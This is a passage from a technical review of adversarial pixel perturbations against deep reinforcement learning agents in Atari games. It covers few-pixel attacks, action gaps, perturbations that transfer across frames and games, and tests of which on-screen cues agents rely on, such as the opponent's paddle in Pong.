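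A comparison with strikes at every decision also doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the timing rule, because an attacker who struck at a random 25% of decisions might do nearly as well. Kos and Song's Pong experiment provides better evidence, since strikes guided by the critic did far more harm than a similar number of evenly spaced ones. *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* criticises the earlier timing rules as heuristics without theoretical principles. It proposes an alternative for continuous control, where actions are quantities such as forces, so it doesn't settle how much timing rules help in Atari.

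### Reusing an edit on the next frame

A search of 400 queries is slow for a live game. At 15 decisions a second, the attacker has about 67 milliseconds per decision, or 0.17 milliseconds per query if the queries run one after another. Tekgul and colleagues needed much longer than that for a single FGSM perturbation. Experimenters can pause the emulator while they search, but an attacker on a running game can't.

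Qu, Ong and Gupta (2021), in *Frame-Correlation Transfers Trigger Economical Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, reduced computing time by starting each search from solutions that had worked on earlier frames. The simplest version adds the earlier solution to the new search's starting population. They also tried transfers based on random projections and on principal components. In tests on six Atari games and four policies, they often cut the computing time to nearly zero.

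An old solution often works because little changes from one decision to the next. The ball and the paddles move by a few pixels, and most of the background stays the same. If the edited pixel lies in the background, the filters that cover it receive nearly the same input as before, so the edit shifts the logits by nearly the same amount. In the example with three logits, the edit raised the rival action's logit by 0.8 relative to the original action's, which was more than enough to close the gap of 0.5. The same edit keeps working as long as the gap stays below 0.8 and the agent still prefers the same action. It may stop working when the ball passes over the pixel, when the ball comes so close that the gap jumps, or when the best move changes. Kos and Song reused whole-screen perturbations over ten frames of Pong, which suggests that such changes are often slow enough for an old edit to keep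 working.

Hou and colleagues measured the saving for four-pixel edits in three games, using agents trained with ACKTR, an actor-critic method. For each target frame, they supplied solutions from 1,000 other frames, of which 24%, 14% or 4% were useful for the target. The table shows the range, across those three settings, of the generation in which F first rose above zero.

| Game | Search from scratch | Earlier solution added at the start | Continual learning from earlier solutions (sTrEO) |
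|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 49 to 69 | 33 to 44 | 8 to 13 |
| Q*bert | 40 to 45 | 30 to 37 | 6 to 17 |
| Seaquest | 85, 86 and no success | 43 to 57 | 5 |

The method in the last column, sTrEO, learns during the search which earlier frames are relevant and samples new edits from a statistical model of their solutions. It needs far fewer queries, but the modelling made it slower than the search from scratch over a full 1,000 queries. Hou and colleagues fixed the share of useful frames in advance and counted a frame as useful only after checking that its solutions sped up the attack on the target. The table therefore doesn't show how often an arbitrary earlier frame would help.

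Qu and colleagues' 2019 limit of 400 queries allows about 40 generations. The column for the search from scratch shows that Hou and colleagues needed at least that many in every game, and more than twice as many in Seaquest. On those frames, a search with the 2019 limit would often have run out of queries before it changed the action. The two studies may differ in the details of the search, and Hou and colleagues attacked chosen target frames instead of whole games, but four pixels and 400 queries evidently don't suffice on every frame. This is compatible with the large losses in score, because an attacker can make the agent lose a game without succeeding every time.

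### What does "one pixel" mean?

The edits apply to the preprocessed observation, not the original screen image. If resizing averages neighbouring pixels, an attacker who can only draw on the screen would have to recolour a block of about five screen pixels to get the full effect of one edited pixel, and some of the change would also affect adjacent pixels in the observation.

*Expecting the unexpected from AI* (2020), an article from A*STAR, the Singapore research agency where some of the researchers worked, misleadingly describes the altered pixels as being in the game environment. Neither the game nor its picture changed. The article also takes the result as a sign that such agents would cope poorly with highly variable places such as roads. But the search picked each edit because it fooled the policy on that frame. A dead pixel or a speck of dirt is more like a random edit, and the experiments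 don't show that random one-pixel changes do much harm.

It is also unclear whether a one-pixel edit changes one frame of the stack or all four. Qu and colleagues' figure of 0.01% of the input fits both readings, because one value in a single frame is the same fraction as four values in the full stack. Hou and colleagues describe an encoding with numbers for position and brightness but none for the frame, so the search can't choose among the four frames. The edit must go either to a fixed frame, such as the newest, or to the same position in all four. Editing all four frames gives the attacker more power, because the network would receive a dot that stays still through the whole stack. It would also be open to Hussenot and colleagues' objection about altering stored frames. In the notation of the 2026 study of image classifiers, the edited pixel would have C = 4 instead of C = 1.

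A small change made on the screen can also lower an agent's score, at least in Pong. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an attack that finds the ball in the full 210 × 160 frames and moves it down by up to seven pixels before the frames are shrunk for a DQN agent. The agent puts its paddle too low and misses, and its average score falls as the shift grows. Only a few pixels change, and the change survives preprocessing. However, the attack moves the ball in all four frames at every decision, and it gives the agent false information about the object it most needs to follow. Like the fake ball drawn by Huang and colleagues' attack, this change is quite different from a stray dot in the background.

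Few-pixel attacks on Atari agents have had little follow-up. A literature search for work from 2024 to 2026 found only Hou and colleagues' benchmark, which measures the speed of the attack's search rather than the agent's loss of score. Newer attacks, such as those by He and colleagues and in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, don't limit how many pixels they change.

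The search found no few-pixel study of Ms Pacman, which was not among Qu and colleagues' six games. Agents in that game are vulnerable to changes in the whole picture. Lin and colleagues lowered their scores with timed attacks, and in *PGN* a repeated-gradient attack cut an agent's score from 2,155 to 222. Neither result shows what changing one pixel would do. The figures from Breakout are a poor basis for guessing, because Ms Pacman has four ghosts and a maze full of dots, and the agent can often recover from a wrong turn.

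## Why can one small region tip the choice of action?

A DQN agent picks the action with the highest score, so editing a few pixels can change its choice if the edit shifts the scores enough to put the second-best action ahead. This may take only a small change inside the network.

### How close are the scores?

In Atari games, the Q-values of the best actions are often very close. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) measured the action gap, the difference between the two highest Q-values, in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. For an agent trained on Seaquest with Double DQN, a version of DQN that corrects its tendency to overestimate values, the gap averaged about 0.04, while the average state value was about 15. If one of the two Q-values changes by 0.3% and the other stays the same, the second-best action can become the best.

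The gaps are small partly because each action lasts a short time. The agent chooses about 15 times a second, and a Q-value assumes good play from the next decision on, so a wrong move usually loses only the reward that the agent can't recover afterwards. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that an action's value differs from the value of the state by an amount proportional to h, the time between decisions, plus a remainder that shrinks faster than h. Halving h therefore roughly halves the gap. This rule is for very short intervals, and at 15 decisions a second one move can still be decisive, as when the ball reaches the paddle in Pong. In many other states the choice hardly matters. Wang and colleagues give the example of Enduro, a racing game in which steering left or right matters only when a collision is near.

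When the gap is small, taking the second-best action once lowers the expected return only slightly, but repeated mistakes add up. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with an agent that can eat cake for an immediate reward, at a 50% risk of entering a bad state permanently. Eating once and then abstaining lowers the expected return by ε compared with never eating. Eating at every opportunity lowers it by ε/(1 − γ/2), where γ is the discount on later rewards. This is nearly 2ε when γ is close to 1.

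An attacker has many more opportunities than that in an Atari game. With a typical γ of 0.99, the weights on all future decisions add up to 100. If the Q-values are accurate and the gaps stay the same size, an agent forced to take the second-best action every time in Seaquest would lose about 100 × 0.04 = 4 of its 15 units of value. The real loss could well be larger, because an agent under attack is likely to end up in situations where the next move matters more.

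The order of the scores is also unstable during training. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) compared agents' choices before and after a single training update in 15 Atari games. On average, one update changed a Double DQN agent's preferred action in about 9% of states. Late in training, the figure for Pong was still about 5%, although the agent's play was arguably optimal. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change 10% of the choices, the median answer was 1,000.

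Most of the swaps were not between equivalent actions, and a training method that widens action gaps made swaps rarer. However, changes to the network's weights caused these swaps. They show that the order of the scores changes easily, but not how many pixels must change to alter it.

### Gap and slope

The pixel change needed to swap two actions depends on the gap and on how steeply the gap responds to the pixels. Let D(x) be the best action's Q-value minus the runner-up's. If D is roughly linear near the observation x, a change spread over the whole screen can swap the two actions once its size per value exceeds

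ε ≈ D / Σ_i |∂D/∂x_i|

A single pixel i can do so if |∂D/∂x_i|, multiplied by how far the pixel can still move in the right direction, exceeds D.

The gap alone is therefore a poor measure of robustness. Multiplying every Q-value by ten would make both the gap and the slopes ten times larger, so the same edits would still change the action. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the corresponding condition for linear classifiers, where small perturbations can succeed if the score is much smaller than the length of the weight vector.

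When the gap between action values shrinks, its sensitivity to the input can shrink too. Wang and colleagues' network has one stream that estimates the value of the state and another that estimates the differences between actions, and they computed how strongly each stream responds to each pixel. The second stream was nearly insensitive to the image in an Enduro frame with no cars directly ahead, but in a frame with a car immediately in front, it responded to that car. These are only two frames, but they suggest that a near-tie between actions doesn't have to be fragile.

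Recent measurements mostly concern the gap between actions' Q-values. Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, trained DQN agents in 57 Atari games with and without an extra final layer that adds a multiple of the outputs' mean to every output. With a multiple of 2, outputs of 3 and 1 become 7 and 5. The network can therefore produce large Q-values from small numbers while keeping the difference between them.

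In most games the layer increased the relative gap, which is the action gap divided by the size of the average Q-value. But it also made the Q-values much smaller, which raises the relative gap even if the action gap stays the same. Nagarajan and colleagues didn't test altered pixels, so it is unclear whether the layer makes agents more robust to such changes.

*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) connects the gap between the two highest Q-values to perturbations, for agents that receive observations with random noise added. It derives a radius of protection, measured in perturbation size, that grows with this gap, and it trains agents to widen the gap. The noise matters because averaging over it limits how steeply the Q-values can change with the input.

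### Many tiny changes or one large one

In a linear model, D is a weighted sum of the 28,224 input values, so two very different changes can shift it by almost the same amount.

| | Whole screen | One pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Values changed | 28,224 | 1 |
| Change to each value | 0.001 | 1 (black to white) |
| Size of the weight | 0.01 on average | 0.3 |
| Shift in D | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The whole-screen column shows the earlier FGSM example, in which tiny effects add up over all the inputs. The effect of the one-pixel change depends only on that pixel's weight, which is 30 times the average here.

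Such a large weight may be rare. If the weights followed a bell curve with the same average size, the largest of the 28,224 would be about 0.05, and a shift of 0.28 would take about six pixels. But the attacker seldom needs to shift D that far. For the gap of 0.02 in the earlier Pong example, any weight above 0.02 is enough, and about a tenth of the weights on the bell curve are that large. A black pixel can only become brighter, so about half of these weights have the wrong sign, but more than a thousand pixel values could still each swap the two actions. In this model, near-ties make one-pixel edits easy even if no pixel has an exceptional weight.

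Real networks depart from the linear model because their units switch on and off. A network is exactly linear only while no unit switches. Its effective weights change when units do switch, so a pixel that matters in one frame may have no effect in another. Changing every pixel by 0.001 switches few units, but turning a single pixel from black to white can switch many, so the linear calculation is more reliable for faint whole-screen changes than for edits to a few pixels.

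*Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) uses curvature to detect attacks on Atari agents. A quadratic approximation to the policy's loss around an observation helps to tell clean observations from perturbed ones. If the loss were linear, its curvature would be zero everywhere and couldn't separate them. However, the usual loss includes a softmax, which is curved even when the scores are linear, so this result doesn't prove that the scores are nonlinear.

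Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, show why an edit that crosses many linear regions can still change only a few pixels. Suppose a network has m outputs, and an attacker wants to edit one image until the network gives the outputs it gives for another. The attacker edits the image in steps, each small enough to stay within one linear region. Each step requires solving m linear equations, which the attacker can do by adjusting about m pixels. The attacker adjusts the same pixels at every step, so the whole edit changes only about m pixels, however many regions it crosses.

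In their experiment with ten classes of handwritten digits, changing the same 11 pixels in different ways could make the network classify a digit as any other. Atari games have between 3 and 18 actions, so by this argument a similar number of pixels may be enough to change the action, or fewer if the attacker only needs to reverse the order of two scores. But the argument allows pixel values far beyond black and white, so such an edit may not exist in a real frame.

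### The path of one pixel

The 2013 network had two layers of filters. Wang and colleagues describe the three-layer version that became standard soon afterwards. The filters slide across their input in steps called strides. Because their windows overlap, one pixel affects more and more positions deeper in the network.

| Layer | Filter width | Stride | Output positions | Positions one pixel can reach |
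|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 4 | 20 × 20 | up to 4 of 400 |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 9 × 9 | up to 9 of 81 |
| Third | 3 | 1 | 7 × 7 | up to 25 of 49 |

In the first layer, windows eight pixels wide start every four pixels, so each pixel falls into at most two windows in each direction, horizontal and vertical. The outputs of those two windows fall into at most three windows of the second layer in each direction, and the outputs of those three fall into at most five windows of the third.

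The third layer has 64 filters, so one pixel can influence up to 25 × 64 = 1,600 of the layer's 3,136 output values. The next layer combines all 3,136, so every action's score can depend on every pixel. These are upper limits, because units that are switched off pass nothing on, and positive and negative contributions can cancel out.

A pixel's reach also depends on its location. A pixel near the centre of the frame reaches between 16 and 25 of the 49 positions, but one in the 4 × 4 block at a corner reaches only one position in each layer. An edit in the corner can still affect every action, but through far fewer positions.

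An edit's reach matters less than usual when the edit looks like part of the game, because the filters already respond to game objects. These objects are tiny in the observation. Shrinking the screen to 84 × 84 turns an object eight pixels wide and ten high into a patch of about four by four, and a ball or a shot may fill only one or two pixels. Changing a few pixels can therefore add an object, erase one, or move one by doing both. The fake ball that Huang and colleagues found in Pong is an example of an added object.

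The first-layer filters have separate weights for each of the four frames in the stack, so the network can detect motion. If an edit moves the ball in only the newest frame, it changes the ball's apparent speed as well as its position. This does not show whether the agent relies on the ball, the opponent's paddle or something else.

### Directions that work across frames and games

Some perturbations work far beyond the frame they were computed for. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs*, tested this with Double DQN agents in six Atari games (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is a formal description of a task, here a game). Korkmaz took a random frame, searched for the smallest perturbation that would change the agent's action there, and scaled it to a fixed ℓ2 length at which random noise did little harm. Korkmaz then added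 this same perturbation to every observation in a different episode or a different game.

The table shows the average damage over ten episodes from perturbations found by an elastic-net search, which favours changing fewer pixels. Damage of 0% corresponds to the agent's normal score, and 100% to the score from choosing the worst action at every decision.

| Game | New perturbation for each frame | One from the same game | One from another game | Random noise |
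|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 65% | 76% | 50% | 8% |
| Road Runner | 82% | 96% | 82% | 3% |
| James Bond | 10% | 61% | 91% | 4% |
| Crazy Climber | 75% | 98% | 99% | 5% |
| Time Pilot | 82% | 52% | 31% | 3% |
| Pong | 100% | 100% | 95% | 5% |

In James Bond, a constant perturbation did six times as much damage as perturbations designed for each frame. The constant perturbation repeatedly pushed the agent towards the same action, which kept it from jumping far enough over obstacles, whereas the frame-by-frame perturbations led to a variety of actions. This result contrasts with the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), which describes constant masks as less effective because they are not designed for each frame.

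In Crazy Climber, 71% of the changed decisions switched to a single action, and the agent got stuck where any other action would probably have freed it. The share was 35% in James Bond and 19% in Time Pilot.

The sharing depends heavily on how one computes the perturbation. Korkmaz also used the Carlini–Wagner method, which minimises the perturbation's ℓ2 length without favouring changes to fewer pixels. A single perturbation of this kind caused 100% damage in Pong but only 12% in Bank Heist and 2% in James Bond. One computed in another game caused 97% damage in Pong but no more than 4% in Bank Heist, Crazy Climber and Time Pilot, about as little as random noise.

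Perturbations from ordinary agents also harmed agents trained to resist attack. Within the same game, the damage was 40% in Road Runner, 76% in Bank Heist and 100% in Pong.

Korkmaz concludes that agents in different games learn related features that are useful but easily disturbed. The consistent shifts towards one action fit this conclusion, but the comparison with random noise is a weak test of it. Filters largely average out noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel, while a perturbation from a network has spatial structure. A fairer control would be a structured pattern of the same length that is not derived from a trained agent.

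There is some evidence that such patterns also do harm. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) found that changes chosen without reference to the policy did more damage than computed attacks, even though they altered the image less by a measure of perceptual similarity. Damage from another game's perturbation may therefore reflect how these networks process unfamiliar patterns in general more than it reflects features the two agents share.

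### Why are the networks so sensitive?

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute the sensitivity of neural networks to their nearly linear behaviour. This explains why one-step attacks work on Atari agents and why random noise has so little effect. It also offers a simple reason why the same perturbation can work on many frames of a game. Korkmaz proves that for a linear policy, under some conditions on the weights and the gaps, adding the weight vector of a harmful action lowers the agent's reward across many states. It is harder to explain in this way why the same perturbation can work in different games, because the agents have different weights and often different sets of actions.

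Korkmaz's explanation comes from research on image classifiers. Training data can contain patterns that predict the right answer but that a tiny change to the image can reverse, and training a network only for accuracy doesn't discourage it from using them. Such patterns might account for some of the sensitivity of trained agents, but a network can be sensitive without having learned them. Hussenot and colleagues controlled the actions of an untrained network in Space Invaders with changes to its input of less than three grey levels.

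The same experiment is evidence that narrow training data isn't the full explanation. An agent sees only the frames that its own play produces, and Wang and colleagues warn that it could do well in a deterministic game by memorising a sequence of moves. They therefore also tested agents from positions that a human expert had reached. Their main agent's median score fell from 152% to 117% of human performance, which suggests some dependence on familiar situations. Tretschk and colleagues found that agents trained on more frames were harder to steer, but those agents had also followed a different exploration schedule. Neither result shows how much narrow data alone affects sensitivity to pixels.

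Small action gaps make this worse, and they may partly explain why the untrained network was so easy to steer. But Lin et al. and Qu et al. deliberately attacked frames on which the agent strongly preferred some actions to others, and still did great damage. On such frames, the slope must be steep or the edit must change something the network relies on.

Separating these explanations would require measuring the gap and the slope on the same frames and comparing them with the smallest edit that changes the action. Even then, a shallow slope can mislead, as Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found with image classifiers in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*. They trained some classifiers in the usual way and others by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct label. On a set of small photographs, a repeated-gradient attack left the ordinary classifier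 with 5% accuracy and the one trained by reinforcement learning with 56%.

The classifiers trained by reinforcement learning had smaller gradients with less stable directions, so the attack made little progress. But perturbations computed on ordinary classifiers still fooled them, which shows that damaging inputs existed and that the attack couldn't reliably find them by following the gradient. The same could be true of Atari agents that withstand a gradient attack, including the A3C and TRPO agents that resisted FGSM better than DQN in Huang and colleagues' study.

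## Which things on the screen do agents rely on?

A few-pixel edit can change an agent's action because it alters something the agent relies on, such as the ball in Pong, or because small changes to pixels with no meaning in the game have a large effect on the network's output. This second kind of fragility is a different fault from relying on a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the right action in training but isn't what the task is about. An agent that relies on a shortcut should fail in a predictable way once the cue stops predicting the right action, even if every object on the screen looks normal. A fragile agent may use all the right cues and still fail when a few pixels change in brightness by amounts that no player would care about.

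Researchers have looked for shortcuts by planting a cue in the picture, by reading saliency maps and by changing the game itself.

### A planted cue

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame. The brightness of these pixels encoded the action a strong expert agent was most likely to take. They trained one group of agents to predict the expert's policy from these frames, and trained a control group the same way but with random values for the hint pixels. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level on average, and Greydanus and colleagues couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

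Greydanus and colleagues made saliency maps by blurring one small region of the frame at a time. In all three games they tried, the maps of the agents with useful hints did differ clearly from those of the control agents. The hint pixels stood out, although in some frames the ball did too.

They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without maps and then with them. After each pair of videos, the students said which agent had the more robust strategy.

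| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% (11 students) | 58.1% (18 students) |
| Agent with useful hints | 48.4% (15 students) | 25.8% (8 students) |
| Can't tell | 16.1% (5 students) | 16.1% (5 students) |

The maps also changed what the students thought the hinted agent was using. 67.7% named the ball without the maps, and 67.7% named the hint pixels when they had the maps.

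This is modest evidence that maps help people. Seven more students chose the control agent after seeing the maps, but 13 of the 31 still didn't. Everyone watched the plain videos first, so some or all of the gain may have come from watching a second time.

Greydanus and colleagues report no test in which they changed the hints during play, so it is also unclear how much the hinted agents depended on them. If they had replaced each correct hint with a wrong one, an agent that depended on the hints would have played badly, while a control agent should have played as before. The saliency maps come close to this test, since blurring the hint changed the logits, but a change in the logits doesn't always change the action or lower the score. The "right" answer in the survey is therefore based on how the agents were trained, not on a measurement of which was more robust.

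The training method made the cue unusually easy to learn. The agents were trained by supervised imitation, so the network had to predict the expert's action on every frame, and the hint showed that action. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has no such labels and would have to learn from its score that following the hint helps. The experiment shows that a map can reveal a strong cue where a player has no reason to look. Natural shortcuts can be harder to spot, because the cue may be an object that a sensible player would also watch.

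### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, an agent can estimate the ball's height from the height of the computer opponent's paddle, which follows the ball up and down with a small delay. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996.

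Delfosse and colleagues designed agents called SCoBots to be easy to inspect. A SCoBot receives a list of the objects on the screen, computes relations between them, such as distances, and chooses an action with a decision tree. In Pong, they found that the tree based a decision on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They suggest that the opponent's paddle is a more reliable signal because the ball flickers.

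A pixel-based agent has no decision tree to inspect, so researchers tested such agents by changing the game. In one version of Pong, the opponent still plays but is invisible. Both the pixel agents and the SCoBots, trained on ordinary Pong, fell to the level of random play. This result is consistent with the shortcut of relying on the opponent's position. For the pixel agents, it is also consistent with a general fragility to changes in the image, because every frame now lacks an object that was present throughout training.

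Another version, called LazyEnemy, avoids this problem. The opponent returns the ball and then stands still until the agent has hit it back. The ball and both paddles look normal, but the opponent's vertical position no longer matches the ball's while the ball travels towards the agent, which is when the agent most needs to know where the ball is going.

To make this change, the program in *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) compares the ball's position with its previous one at each step. If the ball is moving towards the agent, the program resets the opponent's position in the console's memory to where the opponent was when it hit the ball. The game stores this position in two memory cells, 21 and 50, but it overwrites cell 50 at the next step, so only a change to cell 21 has an effect.

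Three studies give scores for this version. The last column of the table counts from the lowest possible score, −21.

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on pixels (2024) | 16.0 | −12.6 | 23% |
| Agent with the usual pixel input (2025) | 21.0 | −4.4 | 40% |
| Agent with a list of object properties (2025) | 21.0 | −21.0 | 0% |
| IMPALA on pixels (2025) | 9 | 6 | 90% |

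The first row is from *HackAtari*. PPO agents trained on LazyEnemy from the start averaged 18.1, so the changed game is no harder to learn. The drop must come from what the other agents learned in ordinary Pong. With a score of −12.6, those agents still won about eight points to the opponent's 21, whereas random play wins about one. The study also tested people, but they averaged −13.7 in ordinary Pong and −12.2 against the lazy opponent, so they played too badly for the comparison to be very informative.

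The second and third rows are from *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025), which compared agents that played the same game with different kinds of input. The agent that received a list of object properties lost every point, which suggests that it depended almost entirely on the opponent. An agent that saw the picture with the background masked out still scored 20. So agents can learn to rely on different things in the same game, depending on the form of their input.

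The last row is from Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. IMPALA is an actor-critic method designed to train on many machines at once. Its performance barely dropped against the lazy opponent, but it also played ordinary Pong much worse than the other agents. It may have learned to follow the ball, or it may not have learned the shortcut yet.

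The SCoBots are further evidence that agents use the opponent's position as a shortcut but don't need it. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects, the agents learned to win at ordinary Pong and could also play against the invisible opponent. They returned steep shots that were hard for the opponent to reach.

Greydanus and colleagues concluded that their Pong agent was exploiting a deterministic game. As the ball approached, the saliency map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, and did not highlight the ball. After the agent had hit a "kill shot", which the opponent couldn't return, the map centred on the ball. They reasoned that because the ball and the opponent moved predictably, the agent could carry out a precise series of actions without attending much to either.

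These two accounts could both be right because they concern different agents. Greydanus and colleagues studied an A3C agent that received one frame at a time and kept a memory of earlier ones. The pixel agents in the SCoBots study received four frames at a time and trained in a version of Pong that randomly repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, which makes a memorised series of moves unreliable.

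The A3C agent's memory also makes its map harder to interpret. Greydanus and colleagues blurred only the current frame, so the agent could still estimate the ball's position from its memory of earlier frames. The ball may therefore barely show on the map even if the agent relies on it, because the newest frame adds little to the information already in memory.

A low score in LazyEnemy would not show whether an agent uses the opponent as a stand-in for the ball or has memorised its own moves, because either kind of agent would fail once the opponent behaved differently. The position of the agent's paddle would be better evidence. An agent that uses the opponent should stop its paddle at a height that depends on where the motionless opponent is, whereas an agent that has memorised its moves should keep moving its paddle along the usual path.

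### Shields in Space Invaders

In Space Invaders, shields between the player's ship and the aliens stop shots from both sides. Greydanus and colleagues found that half-trained agents fired upwards without aiming, and that their saliency maps centred on the shield in front of the ship. Fully trained agents aimed at individual aliens, but their maps still highlighted the area above the ship, perhaps because it shows whether the ship has cover or a clear shot.

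Removing the shields reduced the average score of PPO agents from 724 to 496 in the 2024 *HackAtari* experiments. Agents trained without shields from the start scored 1,181, so an agent can score more without them if it adapts to their absence. The original agents' drop in score doesn't show that they relied on a shortcut, because shields are part of the task, and an agent that had sensibly learned to shelter behind them would also lose points when they disappeared.

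In a gentler test, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) moved the shields by one or three screen pixels. The best way to play hardly changes, so an agent that has learned what shields do should barely need to adjust. Shrinking the screen to 84 × 84 reduces the one-pixel shift to at most about half an input pixel, and the three-pixel shift to at most about one and a half.

Such a shift, however, changes the observation substantially. If resizing averages neighbouring pixels, moving a shield's edge by half an input pixel changes the brightness there by up to half the contrast between the shield and the background. This happens along many edges and in all four frames. The change is far larger in ℓ∞ norm than the perturbations in most FGSM attacks, although it was not chosen to harm the agent.

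If an agent does worse after the shift, it may have learned to line up its ship with the exact position of the shields, or its network may react badly to changed edges anywhere on the screen. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could change a similar number of pixels by a similar amount in a part of the screen that doesn't matter to play.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests agents in Breakout by recolouring either the bricks or the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels. The study repeats both tests on ten agents per algorithm after every million training steps, and compares the lost reward with the game objects that the agents attend to. If agents lost reward only when the bricks changed colour, that would suggest they rely on the bricks, while similar losses in both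 tests would suggest they are fragile to colour changes in general. However, the tests are matched only in roughly how many pixels they change, and the same change in brightness may have a different effect elsewhere on the screen.

### Corridors and mazes in Ms Pacman

Ms Pacman eats dots as it moves through a maze, so the corridors it has visited look different from the others. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that several partly trained agents seemed to use the corridors to track where Ms Pacman was. The saliency maps didn't highlight the ghosts, or even the figure of Ms Pacman, and the agents failed to avoid the ghosts.

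Greydanus and colleagues traced this to the reward. When a ghost catches Ms Pacman, the agent receives a reward of zero. A person understands at once that being caught is bad, but the agent has to learn it from the points it no longer collects. That signal is weak if Ms Pacman has lives left and soon returns to eating dots.

The idea that agents use the corridors to locate themselves is only a hypothesis based on saliency maps, and it concerns weak A3C agents that never reached human level in Ms Pacman. A direct test would restore the dots in a cleared corridor, or erase them from an unvisited one, without moving Ms Pacman. An agent that uses the corridors to locate itself should then act as if it were somewhere else. An agent that only uses the dots to decide where to eat next should head for the new dots or avoid the empty corridor.

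The A3C agents' maps for two other games they played poorly suggest similar problems. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between ice platforms, the agent's map highlighted the goal at the top of the screen instead of the next platform. In Enduro, it highlighted the distant mountains instead of a nearby car, possibly because the mountains help with steering.

Changing the maze tests a different kind of reliance. The 2024 *HackAtari* study moved trained PPO agents to a maze with another layout.

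| | Original maze | New maze |
|---|---|---|
| PPO trained on the original maze | 2,312 | 456 |
| PPO trained on the new maze | not given | 2,228 |
| People | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Random play | not given | 135 |

The new maze was about as easy to learn as the old one, yet agents trained on the old maze lost four fifths of their score in the new one. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the agents follow a remembered pattern instead of navigating. That is plausible, but a new layout moves walls and dots all over the screen, so the network receives a very unfamiliar picture. The drop shows that the agents' skill was specific to the old maze, but not whether they had memorised a route, learned what particular places look like or relied on cleared corridors.

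The human scores are also uncertain, because the average may come from as few as three people and their scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5,097 in the new maze. In the larger 2025 study by Delfosse and colleagues, both agents and people did worse in a new maze. Some of the agents' loss in this game may therefore come from a difficulty that people share, and the earlier improvement in human scores was probably due to chance or practice.

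### What a drop in score can mean

The 2024 collection contained 50 changes to 16 games. Some of the largest score drops it produced have little to do with what agents see. The table gives average scores for PPO agents.

| Change | Trained and tested on the original | Trained on the original, tested on the change | Trained and tested on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
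| Freeway: all cars at the same speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 |
| Boxing: one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but agents can collect more points by staying on the bottom floor and punching monkeys. With no monkeys to punch, they score zero. This shows that they never learned to climb, but it doesn't show whether they relied on a misleading cue in the picture. Agents trained without enemies also scored zero, so the result partly reflects how hard it is to find the reward on the upper floors by trial and error. The Donkey Kong result has the same weakness.

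Disabling an arm in Boxing changes what the agent's actions do, so a policy that was right for the original game may be wrong for the new one. People also scored worse in the new game. The agents' result shows they adapted badly, which is a different failing from relying on the wrong object.

Of the five changes, making all the cars in Freeway black is the cleanest test, because it doesn't affect how the cars move or what the actions do. The agents still lost about a fifth of their score. One possible reason is that they use brightness to predict how fast a car will arrive, since each car normally has a fixed colour and speed. Another is that recolouring ten cars changes many input values at once, which may disrupt the agents even if they don't use brightness in this way. Swapping the cars' colours could help decide between these explanations, by showing whether the agents misjudge each car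 as if it had the speed that normally goes with its new colour.

Changing the appearance of individual objects can help show which ones an agent relies on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* replaced the images of the characters in Amidar, a game about walking around a grid while avoiding enemies. An agent with the usual pixel input scored 555 when the enemies were drawn as pigs, close to its normal 565, but only 150 when the player was drawn as a paint roller. The agent evidently needed to recognise its own character by its appearance. An agent whose input showed every object only as a filled shape scored 541 with the roller, so the change did not make the game harder.

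### Pixels or objects?

The 2025 study by Delfosse and colleagues used the same approach more systematically. It trained agents on the original games and tested them on changed versions without further training. Many of the changes made the games simpler, so a drop in performance on those versions is hard to blame on added difficulty. The study also tested people. It gives their number as 134 in one place, but 128 is better documented, since the appendix reports that 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions.

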